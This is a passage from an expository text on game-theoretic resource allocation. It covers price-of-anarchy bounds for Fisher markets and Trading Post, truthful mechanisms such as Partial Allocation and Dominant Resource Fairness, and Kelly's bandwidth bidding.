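With three players, an equilibrium can also be wasteful, leaving one player worse off without benefiting the others. In an example from Adsul and colleagues, Carol and Dan each have a budget of 1 and value tea at 0.4 and coffee at 0.6. Erin has a budget of 2 and values tea at 0.31 and coffee at 0.69. At the honest prices, 1.6 for tea and 2.4 for coffee, Carol and Dan don't mind which they buy, so Erin can spend her whole budget on coffee, for a value of 0.58. If Carol pretends to want almost nothing but tea and Dan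 almost nothing but coffee, Erin would push the price of coffee up to 3 by still spending everything on it, and would get only 0.46. Her best response is to buy some of each, for a value of 0.52. Carol and Dan get 0.25 each either way.

### Why the loss is at most a factor of 2

For linear valuations and any number of players, Brânzei and colleagues prove that every pure equilibrium has at least half the best possible Nash welfare. To prove this, they consider what each player could get by abandoning the equilibrium and trying to buy the goods that player would have had under honest play.

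Let $x^*$ be the honest allocation, $V_i$ player $i$'s value for their share of it, and $u_i$ their value in equilibrium. The equilibrium prices $p_j$ come from reports that may all be false. Suppose $i$ alone switches to reporting their true values for the goods in their share of $x^*$ and zero for all other goods.

After the switch, the prices that rise go up by at most 1 in total. Any other player who still buys some of these goods finds them the best value for money even at the higher prices. At the old prices they were even better value compared with goods whose prices did not rise, so that player was already spending their whole budget on them. The other players therefore spend no more on these goods than before, and the only new money is player $i$'s budget of 1.

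Player $i$'s share of $x^*$ would have cost $c_i=\sum_j x^*_{ij}p_j$ at the old prices, so it costs at most $1+c_i$ at the new ones. A budget of 1 buys at least the fraction $1/(1+c_i)$ of that share. In equilibrium the switch can't be an improvement, so

$$u_i\ge\frac{V_i}{1+c_i},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{V_i}{u_i}\le 1+c_i.$$

Now add this up over all players. The honest allocation hands out each good only once, so the costs $c_i$ add up to at most the total of the prices, which is $n$. Therefore

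$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{V_i}{u_i}\le 2.$$

The Nash welfare ratio is the geometric mean of the individual ratios $V_i/u_i$. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so the price of anarchy is at most 2.

The proof limits the average loss, and one player can lose more than the average. In the running example, when both players report Alice's values, Alice's ratio is $0.9/0.5=1.8$ and Bob's is $0.9/0.944=0.95$. The proof limits these ratios to 2.8 for Alice and 1.2 for Bob, because the half that Alice wants costs 1.8 and the half that Bob wants costs 0.2.

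### An equilibrium that loses a factor of 1.445

The true price of anarchy may be lower than 2, but it is at least $e^{1/e}$, about 1.445. Brânzei and colleagues prove this lower bound with a market in which some players spend nearly all their money on goods they hardly want.

The main part of the market has $n$ players and $n$ goods, one for each player. There are $k$ specialists, who want only their own good, and $n-k$ intruders, who value their own good at 1 and each specialist's good at a tiny positive amount. The best allocation gives every player their own good, for a value of about 1 each.

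In the equilibrium, the intruders understate how much they want their own goods. They still get all of these goods for almost no money, and they spread the rest of their budgets over the specialists' goods. Nearly all the money of $n$ players is therefore spent on $k$ goods, so each costs about $n/k$. A specialist can afford only the fraction $k/n$ of the one good they want, while the intruders gain very little.

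As in the piano example, an intruder would want to keep lowering the value they report for their own good. Adding two players and one good prevents this. The two new players share the new good, but one of them also slightly values the intruders' goods. If an intruder paid any less for their own good, this player would start buying some of it.

Nash welfare falls from about 1 to about $(k/n)^{k/n}$ as the market grows, so the loss depends on the proportion of specialists.

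| Specialists as a share of the $n$ players | What each specialist keeps | Loss of Nash welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 50% | 1.414 |
| 1/e, about 37% | 37% | 1.445 |
| 1/4 | 25% | 1.414 |
| 1/10 | 10% | 1.259 |

With fewer specialists, each loses more, but they count for less in the geometric mean. The overall loss is greatest when their share is $1/e$. The exact price of anarchy for linear valuations is between this maximum loss and 2.

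### Goods needed in fixed proportions

Leontief valuations make manipulation much more damaging. Suppose Alice and Bob share a computer. Alice's jobs need nine times as much processor time as memory, and Bob's need the reverse. With honest reports, Alice gets 90% of the processor time and 10% of the memory, Bob gets the rest, and each has a value of 0.9.

If Bob is honest, Alice can gain by claiming to need far more memory than she does. Her best report is a ratio of 17 to 9 for processor time to memory. Memory then becomes the bottleneck, with a price of 2, and processor time is free. Bob's budget buys only half of the memory, so his value falls to 0.5. Alice gets the other half and 94% of the processor time, for a value of 0.944. She has no use for about four-fifths of her memory, but claiming it limits how much Bob can run and so leaves more processor time for her.

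Bob can do the same to Alice. The two-player analysis in *The Fisher Market Game* implies that if both players need some of every good, every pure equilibrium gives each of them what an equal split would. Here that is 0.5 each, so even the best equilibrium loses a factor of 1.8. With linear valuations, at least one equilibrium loses nothing.

Brânzei and colleagues also prove that, for any number of players with Leontief valuations, it is always an equilibrium for everyone to claim to need all goods equally. In the worst case, there are $n$ players and $n$ goods, and each player needs only one good, which no one else needs. Honest reports would give everyone a value of 1. In the equilibrium, each player gets $1/n$ of every good and has a value of $1/n$, so all three measures of welfare fall by a factor of $n$.

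None of these players can do better by telling the truth. Suppose there are three players, every good costs 1, and Alice truthfully reports that she needs only the first good. The others still report that they need equal amounts of every good, so only the first good is in short supply. Its price rises to 3, the other prices fall to zero, and Alice's budget buys a third of it, as before. With linear valuations, the others would have stopped buying the first good as soon as its price rose, and she could have bought all of it for 1.

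The proof of the bound of 2 fails here because Alice's report raises a price by 2, twice her budget. When goods are substitutes, other players switch away from a good as its price rises, but when goods are complements, their money goes to the scarcest good, so a single report can redirect everyone's spending. Brânzei and colleagues add that a player can change the price of a good without spending anything on it. The Trading Post mechanism, in which players choose directly how much to spend on each good, removes almost all of this loss.

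The loss can't exceed $n$, because every equilibrium is still proportional. The prices add up to $n$, so a budget of 1 always buys $1/n$ of every good. A player who reports honestly gets the best affordable bundle by their true values, which is worth at least as much as $1/n$ of every good. The argument works for any *concave* valuation, meaning one where extra amounts never become more valuable as a player gets more, including linear and Leontief valuations.

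Brânzei and colleagues describe a truthful alternative, the Partial Allocation mechanism, which guarantees every player at least $1/e$, or 37%, of their value in the honest market outcome. It must leave some goods unallocated to make honest reporting optimal. Its guaranteed loss factor of 2.72 is worse than the Fisher mechanism's factor of 2 for linear valuations, but better than the Fisher mechanism's factor of $n$ for Leontief valuations with three or more players.

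### Losses in the sum of values

*The Fisher Market Game* measures utilitarian welfare instead, scaling valuations so that each player's value for all the goods together is proportional to their budget. Without some such scaling, the loss could be arbitrarily large. Besides linear and Leontief valuations, the paper covers *Cobb-Douglas* valuations, $\prod_j x_{ij}^{v_{ij}}$ with exponents that add up to 1. A player with this kind of valuation spends a fixed share of their budget on each good, whatever the prices.

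| Valuations | How the goods combine | Growth of the utilitarian price of anarchy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | One good can replace another | At least $\sqrt n$, at most $n$ |
| Cobb-Douglas | Fixed shares of spending | $\sqrt n$ |
| Leontief | Fixed proportions | $n$ |

The $\sqrt n$ lower bound again comes from specialists and generalists. Suppose there are ten goods, ten specialists who each want a different good, and 100 generalists who value all goods equally. Even if everyone reports honestly, the total value is only 1.82, while giving every specialist their good would produce 10. Some equilibrium gives the same values as honest reporting, so the price of anarchy is at least 5.5 for these 110 players.

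The paper left open whether the price for linear valuations grows like $\sqrt n$ or faster. The later proof of the bound of 2 contains the answer, because the deviation it uses works for any target allocation. Let $x^*$ now be the allocation with the highest sum of values, $W$. Each player still gets at least $V_i/(1+c_i)$ in equilibrium, and the costs $c_i$ still add up to at most $n$. No $V_i$ exceeds 1, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

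$$\sum_i u_i\;\ge\;\sum_i\frac{V_i}{1+c_i}\;\ge\;\frac{\big(\sum_i V_i\big)^2}{\sum_i V_i(1+c_i)}\;\ge\;\frac{W^2}{2n}.$$

By proportionality, the equilibrium sum is also at least 1. The ratio is therefore at most $2n/W$ and at most $W$, and the smaller of these bounds is at most $\sqrt{2n}$. So with equal budgets, the utilitarian price of anarchy for linear valuations grows like $\sqrt n$, as it does for Cobb-Douglas.

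### Large markets

A player whose budget is a tiny part of the total has little influence on prices, which suggests that lying matters less in a large market. Cole and Tao (2018), in *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency*, prove this for goods that are *gross substitutes*, meaning that raising the price of one good never reduces the demand for another. Linear and Cobb-Douglas valuations have this property.

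They compare equilibrium with the truthful benchmark, because they consider the highest possible sum too demanding. No set of prices may lead to it, as in the market of specialists and generalists. To make the sum meaningful, they scale the players' values so that honest play gives each player a value in proportion to their budget. If there are $m$ goods and the total of all budgets is $L$ times the largest one, selfish play reduces both this sum and Nash welfare by a factor of at most

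$$e^{m/L}.$$

With equal budgets, $L$ is the number of players. For five goods, the limit is 1.65 with 10 players, 1.11 with 50 and 1.01 with 500.

The proof shows that a player who switches to an honest report raises the price of any good by at most the largest budget. If every player has a budget of 1, the average price is $n/m$, so when there are many players for each good, a rise of 1 has little effect on what the player can buy.

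For Nash welfare with linear valuations, this limit is below 2 once there are more than about 1.44 players per good. The market that loses a factor of 1.445 has about as many goods as players, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. Cole and Tao also prove a slightly weaker bound for players who learn from experience instead of starting in equilibrium, if every good has a suitable minimum price.

The result does not extend to Leontief valuations. Suppose $n$ players form $m$ groups of equal size, and each group needs a different good. If everyone reports honestly, each player gets $m/n$ of the good they need. If everyone claims to need all goods equally, each gets only $1/n$ of that good. The loss is a factor of $m$, however many players there are. Adding players makes each one's budget less important, but the others still shift their spending toward the scarcest good.

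### When money is worth keeping

In all these games, players have no use for leftover money. Mehta, Thain and colleagues, in *To Save Or Not To Save*, instead study buyers who value each unit of money they keep at 1. These buyers report their preferences honestly and choose only how much money to bring to the market. The paper compares welfare at equilibrium with welfare when all buyers spend all their money. Welfare here is the total value of the goods to the buyers plus all the money, whether the buyers or the sellers end up with it.

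Strategic play can greatly raise this total. Suppose three buyers compete for one good. Two of them have 1 unit of money each and value the good at 1,000. The third has 18 units and values it at 1. If all three spend all their money, the third buyer gets 90% of the good, and total welfare is about 121. In equilibrium, the third buyer keeps the money, the other two get half the good each, and total welfare rises to 1,020. Larger versions of the example can make the gain arbitrarily large. The third buyer's own payoff rises from 0.9 to 18, whereas lying about tastes in the ordinary Fisher game can at most double a buyer's payoff.

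The increase is so large because the benchmark makes the third buyer spend 18 units on something worth less than 1 to them, which crowds out the people who need it. In other markets, holding money back reduces welfare, but never by more than a factor of 2 for linear or Cobb-Douglas valuations. For linear valuations, the limit falls to $1+1/N$ if every buyer has $N$ identical copies who share the original budget. Some games with linear valuations have no equilibrium, so these limits do not apply to them.

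## Trading Post: spending a budget directly on each good

In the Fisher market mechanism, one player's report can change how everyone else's money is spent. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's Trading Post mechanism, published in 1977, prevents this by doing without reports. Each player again gets a budget of 1 in a currency that is worthless outside the game, but now decides directly how much of it to spend on each good. The players then share each good in proportion to what they spent on it. If player $i$ spends $b_{ij}$ on good $j$, their share of that good is

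$$x_{ij}=\frac{b_{ij}}{\sum_k b_{kj}},\qquad\text{where}\quad \sum_j b_{ij}=1.$$

The total spending on a good acts as its price, so nobody has to calculate prices separately. Players can work out their best responses if they know the others' total spending on each good.

Under Trading Post, a game may have no pure equilibrium if only one player wants a good. In the piano and car example from the last section, Bob again wants to spend as little as possible on the car, which Alice doesn't want, but he loses it if he spends nothing. Brânzei and colleagues therefore assume *perfect competition*, meaning that at least two players want each good. They point out that if only one player wants a good, a mechanism could give it to that player for free.

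If bids were real payments, players would also care about the money they kept, which would make it a different game. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang, 2015) cites a utilitarian price of anarchy of 4/3 for that game.

### Three equilibria in the running example

With linear valuations, a player's last bit of money must buy the same value on every good they spend on, or they would move some of it. If the others spend $d_j$ on good $j$ in total, that value is

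$$\frac{v_{ij}\,d_j}{(b_{ij}+d_j)^2}.$$

The player therefore spends so that the total on each good, including the others' money, is proportional to $\sqrt{v_{ij}d_j}$.

Suppose Bob spends 0.1 on the left half of the cake and 0.9 on the right. For Alice, $v_{ij}d_j$ is 0.09 for both halves, so she wants total spending on the two halves to be equal, and she spends 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right. By symmetry, Bob's spending is also a best response to hers. Each gets 90% of their favourite half and 10% of the other, for a value of 0.82. The best allocation gives them 0.9 each, so both Nash and egalitarian welfare are lower by a factor of 1.10.

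Other equilibria are worse than this one. Feldman, Lai and Zhang, in *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*, study the same game with two computers in place of the two halves, and find that two lopsided equilibria appear when tastes are opposed enough. In one of them, Alice spends 99% of her budget on the left half, while Bob spends 54% of his there and 46% on the right. Because Alice hardly competes for the right half, Bob gets 98% of it with less than half of his money and uses the rest to take 35% of the left half. Alice ends up with 0.585 and Bob with 0.915. In the other lopsided equilibrium, they swap roles.

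The table shows how these losses change if each player values their favourite half at $p$ and the other at $1-p$. The lopsided equilibria exist only when $p$ is above about 0.854.

| $p$ | Each player's value, symmetric | Loss, symmetric | Values, lopsided | Nash loss, lopsided | Egalitarian loss, lopsided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.20 | | | |
| 0.9 | 0.820 | 1.10 | 0.585 and 0.915 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
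| 0.99 | 0.980 | 1.01 | 0.505 and 0.995 | 1.40 | 1.96 |

As tastes become more opposed, the symmetric equilibrium approaches the best allocation, but the lopsided equilibria get worse. At $p=0.9$, even a lopsided equilibrium is better than the Fisher market outcome in which both players report Alice's values. That Fisher market outcome has a Nash loss of 1.31 and an egalitarian loss of 1.8.

So it matters which equilibrium players reach. Feldman and colleagues simulated up to 250 users sharing 100 machines. Users began by spending in proportion to their values, which in the running example is already the symmetric equilibrium, and then repeatedly switched to their best responses. Their spending settled within about five rounds. The sum of their values was then about 90% of the maximum, and each user valued their own share at least 97% as much as anyone else's. The users' preferences were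 random, so these simulations are a better guide to typical cases than to worst cases.

### Why Nash welfare falls by at most half

Brânzei and colleagues prove that Trading Post's Nash price of anarchy is at most 2 for every concave valuation, given perfect competition. For the Fisher mechanism, they proved this bound only for linear valuations. The Trading Post proof has the same outline but is simpler, because the other players' spending stays fixed when one player deviates.

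Let $x^*$ be the allocation with the highest Nash welfare, $V_i$ player $i$'s value for it and $u_i$ their value in equilibrium. Let $p_j$ be the total spending on good $j$ in equilibrium. Suppose player $i$ takes back all their money and spends it again in a way that buys the same fraction, $1/\beta_i$, of everything they would have had in $x^*$. If $b'_{ij}$ is the new spending and $p'_j$ is what the others spend, then

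$$\frac{b'_{ij}}{p'_j+b'_{ij}}=\frac{x^*_{ij}}{\beta_i},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta_i\,b'_{ij}=x^*_{ij}\,(p'_j+b'_{ij}).$$

Now add up the last equation over all goods. The left-hand side comes to $\beta_i$, because the player spends a budget of exactly 1. On the right-hand side, the others' spending $p'_j$ is at most $p_j$, and no share $x^*_{ij}$ exceeds 1. Therefore

$$\beta_i\le 1+c_i,\qquad\text{where}\quad c_i=\sum_j x^*_{ij}\,p_j$$

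is what the player's part of $x^*$ would cost at the equilibrium prices.

With a concave valuation, a fraction $1/\beta_i$ of a bundle is worth at least that fraction of the bundle's value. The switch can't improve on the equilibrium, so $V_i/u_i$ is at most $1+c_i$. (If $\beta_i$ is below 1, the player could buy more than their part of $x^*$, so they must already have at least $V_i$.) The costs $c_i$ again add up to at most $n$, so the bound of 2 follows as it did for the Fisher market.

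The lower bound of 1.445 for linear valuations also holds for Trading Post, because the market of specialists and intruders has an equilibrium there with the same allocation.

A version of the bound applies to charitable food distribution. Feeding America, a large US charity, gives food banks an artificial currency to bid for truckloads of donated food, and the highest bidder gets the whole load. Aggarwal, Mertzanidis and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Delegated Bidding*, prove that the Nash and egalitarian prices of anarchy of such auctions have no upper limit. If the food banks instead shared each load in proportion to their bids, with budgets that match the number of people they serve, the Nash price would be at most 2. The utilitarian and egalitarian prices would be finite for a given set of preferences, but could be large if people wanted only a few kinds of food.

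### Goods needed in fixed proportions

For Leontief valuations, Trading Post often loses no Nash welfare. In the last section's shared computer example, Alice needs nine times as much processor time as memory, and Bob needs the reverse. The best allocation gives each of them a value of 0.9, but every pure equilibrium of the Fisher mechanism gives each of them only 0.5.

Under Trading Post, it is an equilibrium for Alice to spend 0.9 on processor time and 0.1 on memory, and for Bob to do the opposite. Each then gets the two resources in the proportion they need, for a value of 0.9. If Alice tried to reduce Bob's share of memory, as she could in the Fisher market, by moving another 0.1 of her budget to memory, his value would fall to 0.82, but her share of the processor time would also fall, to 0.89. Brânzei and colleagues say that players have to "put their money where their mouth is". Here,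 Alice can make memory more expensive only by spending her own money on it.

This works in general as long as every good has a positive price in the honest market outcome. In equilibrium, no player holds a surplus of any good they need, because they could do better by moving some money from that good to a scarcer one. Each player therefore has a bundle in the right proportions that costs exactly 1. Any better bundle would contain more of every good they need, so it would cost more. Since everyone has the best bundle they can afford and nothing is left over, the outcome is a market equilibrium under the players' true preferences, which maximises Nash welfare.

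Trading Post also rules out the Fisher mechanism's worst equilibrium for Leontief valuations, in which all players act as if they needed every good equally. Suppose three players, each with a budget of 1, spread their money equally over three goods under Trading Post, although Alice needs only the first. She gets a third of that good. If she moves her whole budget there, total spending on it rises from 1 to 5/3 and she gets 60% of it. Equal spending is therefore not an equilibrium under Trading Post, because the others' money stays where they put it, whereas the Fisher mechanism would shift it to the scarcest good.

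### A minimum bid for abundant goods

The exception is goods that are free in the honest market outcome because there is more than enough for everyone. Suppose Alice still needs nine times as much processor time as memory, but Bob now needs equal amounts. They will run out of processor time first, so each wants to spend as little as possible on memory.

This game has no pure equilibrium. In equilibrium, Bob would need to get the same fraction of both resources, or he would move money from one to the other. Trading Post gives out everything, so Alice would also get the same fraction of both. But she needs much less memory than that, so she would do better to spend less on it.

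To fix this, Brânzei and colleagues add a minimum bid $\Delta$, so a player who spends less than $\Delta$ on a good gets none of it. With a minimum of 0.01, Alice and Bob each spend 0.01 on memory and 0.99 on processor time. Each gets half of both resources, which is as good as the honest market outcome.

A pure equilibrium exists for every positive minimum bid $\Delta$. With $m$ goods, if $\Delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/m^2$ for a small $\varepsilon$, the Nash price of anarchy is at most $1+\varepsilon$. With two goods, for example, a minimum bid of 0.25% of the budget limits the loss to at most 1%.

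The proof works because the minimum bid $\Delta$ can tie up only a little of a player's budget. A player who has a surplus of some good must be spending exactly $\Delta$ on it, because otherwise they would lower their bid. At most $(m-1)\Delta$ of their budget is therefore misspent, and redirecting it at current prices would increase their value by a factor of at most $1+\varepsilon$.

Nash welfare is close to optimal when every player is this close to their best affordable bundle. Let $W_i$ be the highest value that player $i$ could buy at the equilibrium prices if supply were unlimited. Their bundle in the allocation with the highest Nash welfare is worth $V_i$ and would cost $c_i$, so a budget of 1 could buy $1/c_i$ times that bundle. Hence $V_i\le c_iW_i$. The costs add up to at most $n$, so their geometric mean is at most 1, and the geometric mean of the $V_i$ can't exceed that of the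 $W_i$. Each player's value in equilibrium is at least $W_i/(1+\varepsilon)$, so the equilibrium Nash welfare is at least $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ times the optimum.

### Aiming for other kinds of welfare

*Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation* (Plaut, 2019) removes the remaining $\varepsilon$ for a special case in which players send data along fixed paths through a network. Each player's value is the smallest capacity they get on any link of their path, so they need equal capacity on all of its links. Replacing the minimum bid with a special type of bid makes every equilibrium exactly optimal.

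Plaut also shows that the designer can choose which kind of welfare the players will maximise by changing the budget limit. If each player's bids must satisfy

$$\sum_j b_{ij}^{\,1-p}\le 1,$$

every equilibrium maximises the power mean with exponent $p$, for any $p$ below 1. Setting $p=0$ gives the ordinary budget and Nash welfare.

Suppose there are two links, one player who needs both, and two players who need one link each. Each player on a single link bids 1. The table shows how the limit affects the player who has to divide their bids.

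| $p$ | Limit on bids | Bid on each of two links | Value to the two-link player | Value to each one-link player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | Sum of square roots | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0 | Sum | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| −1 | Sum of squares | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Lowering $p$ makes it cheaper to spread bids over several links, so players with long paths get more. Plaut gives a separate procedure for egalitarian welfare, but leaves open whether a procedure exists for utilitarian welfare. In this setting, truthful procedures generally cannot maximise any of these measures except egalitarian welfare.

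### What each player can count on

The bound of 2 on Nash welfare allows large losses for individuals, but Trading Post also guarantees every player a proportional share in equilibrium. A player can always divide their budget among the goods in proportion to the others' spending on each. The others spend $n-1$ in total, so this buys $1/n$ of every good, which is worth at least $1/n$ of the value of all the goods together under any concave valuation. A minimum bid reduces the guarantee slightly, to $(1-(m-1)\Delta)/n$.

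Feldman and colleagues report that equilibria with linear valuations can involve some envy when there are more than two players, but a player's value for their own share is always at least 82.8% of their value for anyone else's. With two players, proportionality rules out envy.

Utilitarian welfare can fall much further. Feldman and colleagues use specialists and generalists to prove that the loss can grow like $\sqrt n$ for linear valuations, as in the Fisher market. They also show that it cannot grow faster.

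The bounds on the price of anarchy still hold when players can randomise their bids, unlike in the scheduling game described earlier, where random equilibria were much worse than pure ones. The more a player spends on a good, the less an extra unit of spending adds to their share. Averaging over the others' possible bids preserves these diminishing returns, so each player has a single best response and no reason to randomise. Brânzei and colleagues conclude that every equilibrium is pure for linear valuations and for Leontief valuations with a minimum bid. For other concave valuations, they need a stronger assumption about competition.

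They also prove that pure equilibria exist for a family of valuations that lies between the two extremes,

$$\Big(\sum_j v_{ij}\,x_{ij}^{\,\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho},$$

with $\rho$ at most 1. These valuations are linear at $\rho=1$ and approach Leontief valuations as $\rho$ goes to minus infinity. Perfect competition is enough for existence throughout this family, and only the Leontief limit needs a minimum bid.

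### Making honesty optimal by discarding goods

All these results assume that players reach an equilibrium, which requires them to watch each other's spending and adjust their own. A truthful procedure would spare them this effort. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) introduces one for this purpose, the Partial Allocation mechanism mentioned in the last section.

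The mechanism uses the players' reports to compute the allocation $x^*$ with the highest Nash welfare. For each player $i$, it then computes the best allocation for the others if $i$ were absent, $x^{-i}$. Player $i$ gets only a fraction $f_i$ of their bundle in $x^*$, and the mechanism discards the rest:

$$f_i=\frac{\prod_{k\ne i}v_k(x^*)}{\prod_{k\ne i}v_k(x^{-i})}.$$

The more a player's presence reduces the value the others get, the less that player keeps. In the running example, Bob would have the whole cake, worth 1 to him, if Alice were absent. Her presence reduces this to 0.9, so she keeps 90% of the left half. Bob likewise keeps 90% of his half. Each gets a value of 0.81, and a tenth of the cake goes to waste.

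To see why lying doesn't help, write out what player $i$ receives if the reports lead to some allocation $x$. Under linear or Leontief valuations, a fraction $f_i$ of a bundle is worth the fraction $f_i$ of its value, so player $i$ gets

$$f_i\,v_i(x)=\frac{v_i(x)\prod_{k\ne i}v_k(x)}{\prod_{k\ne i}v_k(x^{-i})}.$$

Player $i$'s report doesn't affect the denominator. The numerator is the product of $i$'s true value and the others' reported values. An honest report makes the mechanism maximise this product, so $i$ can't gain by lying.

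The guarantee that every player keeps at least $1/e$ of their bundle comes from a property of the Nash optimum: moving to another allocation can't produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. If player $i$ left, they would lose 100%, so the others' percentage gains can't exceed 100% in total. The product of the others' values grows most when they all gain equally, by a fraction $1/(n-1)$ each, and therefore

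$$f_i\ge\Big(1+\frac1{n-1}\Big)^{-(n-1)}\ge\frac1e.$$

This minimum is 50% for two players and 44% for three, and it tends to 37% as $n$ grows.

Partial Allocation does worst when there is a single good that everyone wants. With two players, the Nash optimum gives each of them half of the good, and the mechanism lets each keep half of that, so each gets a quarter and half of the good is wasted. With many players, about 63% is wasted. Splitting the good equally would also be truthful here, and Trading Post produces this split because everyone spends their whole budget on the only good. The example also shows that Partial Allocation isn't proportional, although it is envy-free for linear and Leontief valuations.

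However, Partial Allocation protects every player, whereas Trading Post's factor of 2 is only an average. In the market that loses a factor of 1.445, Partial Allocation would let each specialist keep almost all of the only good they want, instead of the 37% they keep under Trading Post, because other players value that good so little. In the running example, Partial Allocation gives Alice 0.81, slightly less than she gets in Trading Post's symmetric equilibrium but much more than the 0.585 she gets in the worse lopsided one.

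Cole and colleagues prove that no truthful procedure for $n$ players can guarantee every player more than a fraction $(n+1)/(2n)$ of their value at the Nash optimum, even with linear valuations. This bound is 75% for two players and falls towards 50% as the number of players grows.

A truthful mechanism can preserve much more of the players' value when many players compete for each good. For linear valuations, Cole and colleagues describe another truthful mechanism that raises prices until it can satisfy each player with part of a single good. If every good costs at least $k$ players' budgets in the honest market outcome, each player gets at least $k/(k+1)$ of the value they would get in that outcome, or 91% when $k$ is 10. Their motivating example is the privatisation of state-owned firms in Czechoslovakia in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms.

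### Dominant Resource Fairness

For Leontief valuations, Dominant Resource Fairness is a truthful rule that doesn't deliberately discard anything useful. Ali Ghodsi and colleagues introduced it in 2011. A player's *dominant* resource is the one for which their need is the largest fraction of the total supply, and the rule makes the players' shares of their dominant resources as equal as possible. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) describes the rule as widely adopted in distributed computer systems.

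In the shared-computer example, Alice's dominant resource is processor time and Bob's is memory. The rule gives each of them 90% of their dominant resource, for a value of 0.9. Suppose Alice tells the lie that worked best against an honest Bob in the Fisher market, claiming to need processor time and memory in a ratio of 17 to 9. The rule must now reserve more memory for her, so it can give each player only 65% of their dominant resource, and her value falls to 0.65. *Multi-resource fairness* (2014) explains that players can't increase their share by exaggerating their need for other resources.

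If each player values all the resources together at 1, their value for a bundle is their share of their dominant resource. The rule therefore maximises egalitarian welfare, and reporting honestly is always a best response. The rule also gives everyone at least as much value as an equal split and leaves no one envying another player's bundle.

The other kinds of welfare can fall. Suppose there are ten resources, ten specialists who each need a different one, and ten generalists who need all of them equally. Eleven players compete for each resource, so the rule gives each player a value of 1/11.

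| | Each specialist | Each generalist | Sum | Nash welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominant Resource Fairness | 0.091 | 0.091 | 1.82 | 0.091 |
| Trading Post equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 0.158 |
| Highest sum | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Under Trading Post, each generalist must spread a budget of 1 over ten resources, so the specialists get more. This outcome maximises Nash welfare. According to Brânzei and colleagues, Ghodsi and colleagues considered the allocation with the highest Nash welfare ideal, and rejected it only because a truthful rule can't produce it. Trading Post produces it in equilibrium, or comes as close as the designer likes, but doesn't make honesty or any other fixed strategy optimal.

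*Multi-resource Fair Allocation with Bounded Number of Tasks in Cloud Computing Systems* (2014) shows that Dominant Resource Fairness can lose a factor of almost $n$ in welfare, measured as the total number of tasks that users can run. In its example, one user's tasks are so small that the total is highest when that user gets everything.

Much of this loss comes from requiring fairness. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) notes that if a rule is envy-free, is truthful, or gives everyone at least the value of an equal split, it cannot improve on the trivial worst-case guarantee. The paper therefore uses a benchmark from *Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Bei, Li and Luo, 2022), which compares a rule only with the best fair allocation. For two resources, Lou and Luo give a truthful rule that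 has the same fairness properties as Dominant Resource Fairness and loses at most a factor of $1+1/n$ against this benchmark, or 10% for ten users.

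## Sharing network links and servers

In Trading Post, players spend an artificial budget that has no other use. The operator of a congested network can apply the same rule to real money. Under a mechanism that Frank Kelly proposed in 1997, each player bids for a link, pays the bid and gets a share of the link's capacity in proportion to it. Players keep any money they don't bid, so they have a reason to bid less.

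### Bidding money for bandwidth

Let the link have a capacity of 1, and let $v_i(x)$ be the amount of money that a share $x$ is worth to player $i$. The valuations are concave. If the others bid $B$ in total, a bid of $w$ gives player $i$ a payoff of

$$v_i\Big(\frac{w}{w+B}\Big)-w.$$

The sum of all bids, $P=w+B$, is the price of the whole link, and everyone pays the same amount per unit of capacity. Kelly assumed that players would take this price as given. Each would then buy capacity until a little more was worth exactly its price, and the sum of the players' values would be as high as possible.

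Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, drop this assumption. For a player who knows that bids affect the price, the best bid is where the derivative of the payoff is zero. In equilibrium, everyone who gets some of the link therefore satisfies

$$v_i'(x_i)\,(1-x_i)=P,$$

and anyone who gets none has $v_i'(0)\le P$. With two or more players and smooth, increasing valuations, there is exactly one equilibrium. A single player has no best bid, because any positive bid wins the whole link.

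The loss comes from the factor $1-x_i$, which appears because a higher bid also raises the price of the capacity a player already has. Extra capacity effectively costs $2P$ for a player with half of the link, but about $P$ for a player with a tiny share. Players with large shares therefore buy too little, and the capacity they leave goes to players who value it less.

In the worst case, Alice values the whole link at 1, and a crowd of small players each value it at about 1/2. Total welfare is highest, at 1, when Alice gets the whole link. In equilibrium, she bids 1/4, the crowd bids 1/4 in total, and she gets half of the link. If she doubled her bid, she would get two-thirds of the link, but her payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.17. Total welfare is $\frac12\cdot1+\frac12\cdot\frac12=\frac34$, so the loss is a factor of 4/3. The loss is smaller with fewer small players. With ten, each must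 value the link at 10/19 for Alice to end up with half, and the loss is a factor of 1.31.

A short calculation shows that nothing worse can happen. Replace each player's valuation with a straight line through zero that has the same slope as the original at the player's equilibrium share. Because the valuations are concave, this lowers equilibrium welfare by at least as much as it lowers the optimum, so the ratio can only rise. The optimum now gives the whole link to the player with the steepest line. If that player has a share $x$ in equilibrium, their slope is $P/(1-x)$, and everyone else who gets capacity has a slope of at least $P$. The ratio is therefore at most

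$$\frac{P/(1-x)}{P\,x/(1-x)+P\,(1-x)}=\frac{1}{1-x+x^2},$$

which is largest at $x=\frac12$, where it equals 4/3.

Johari and Tsitsiklis prove the same bound for networks in which players bid separately on each link, if players can claim capacity for free on links where nobody else bids. The bound also holds when players value combinations of resources, as long as the valuations are concave. The loss can be larger when capacity isn't fixed. In a sequel subtitled *The Case of Elastic Supply*, Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005) let the operator provide more capacity at a cost. Selfish play can then reduce the total value minus this cost by about 34%, a factor of 1.52.

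### What a common price guarantees

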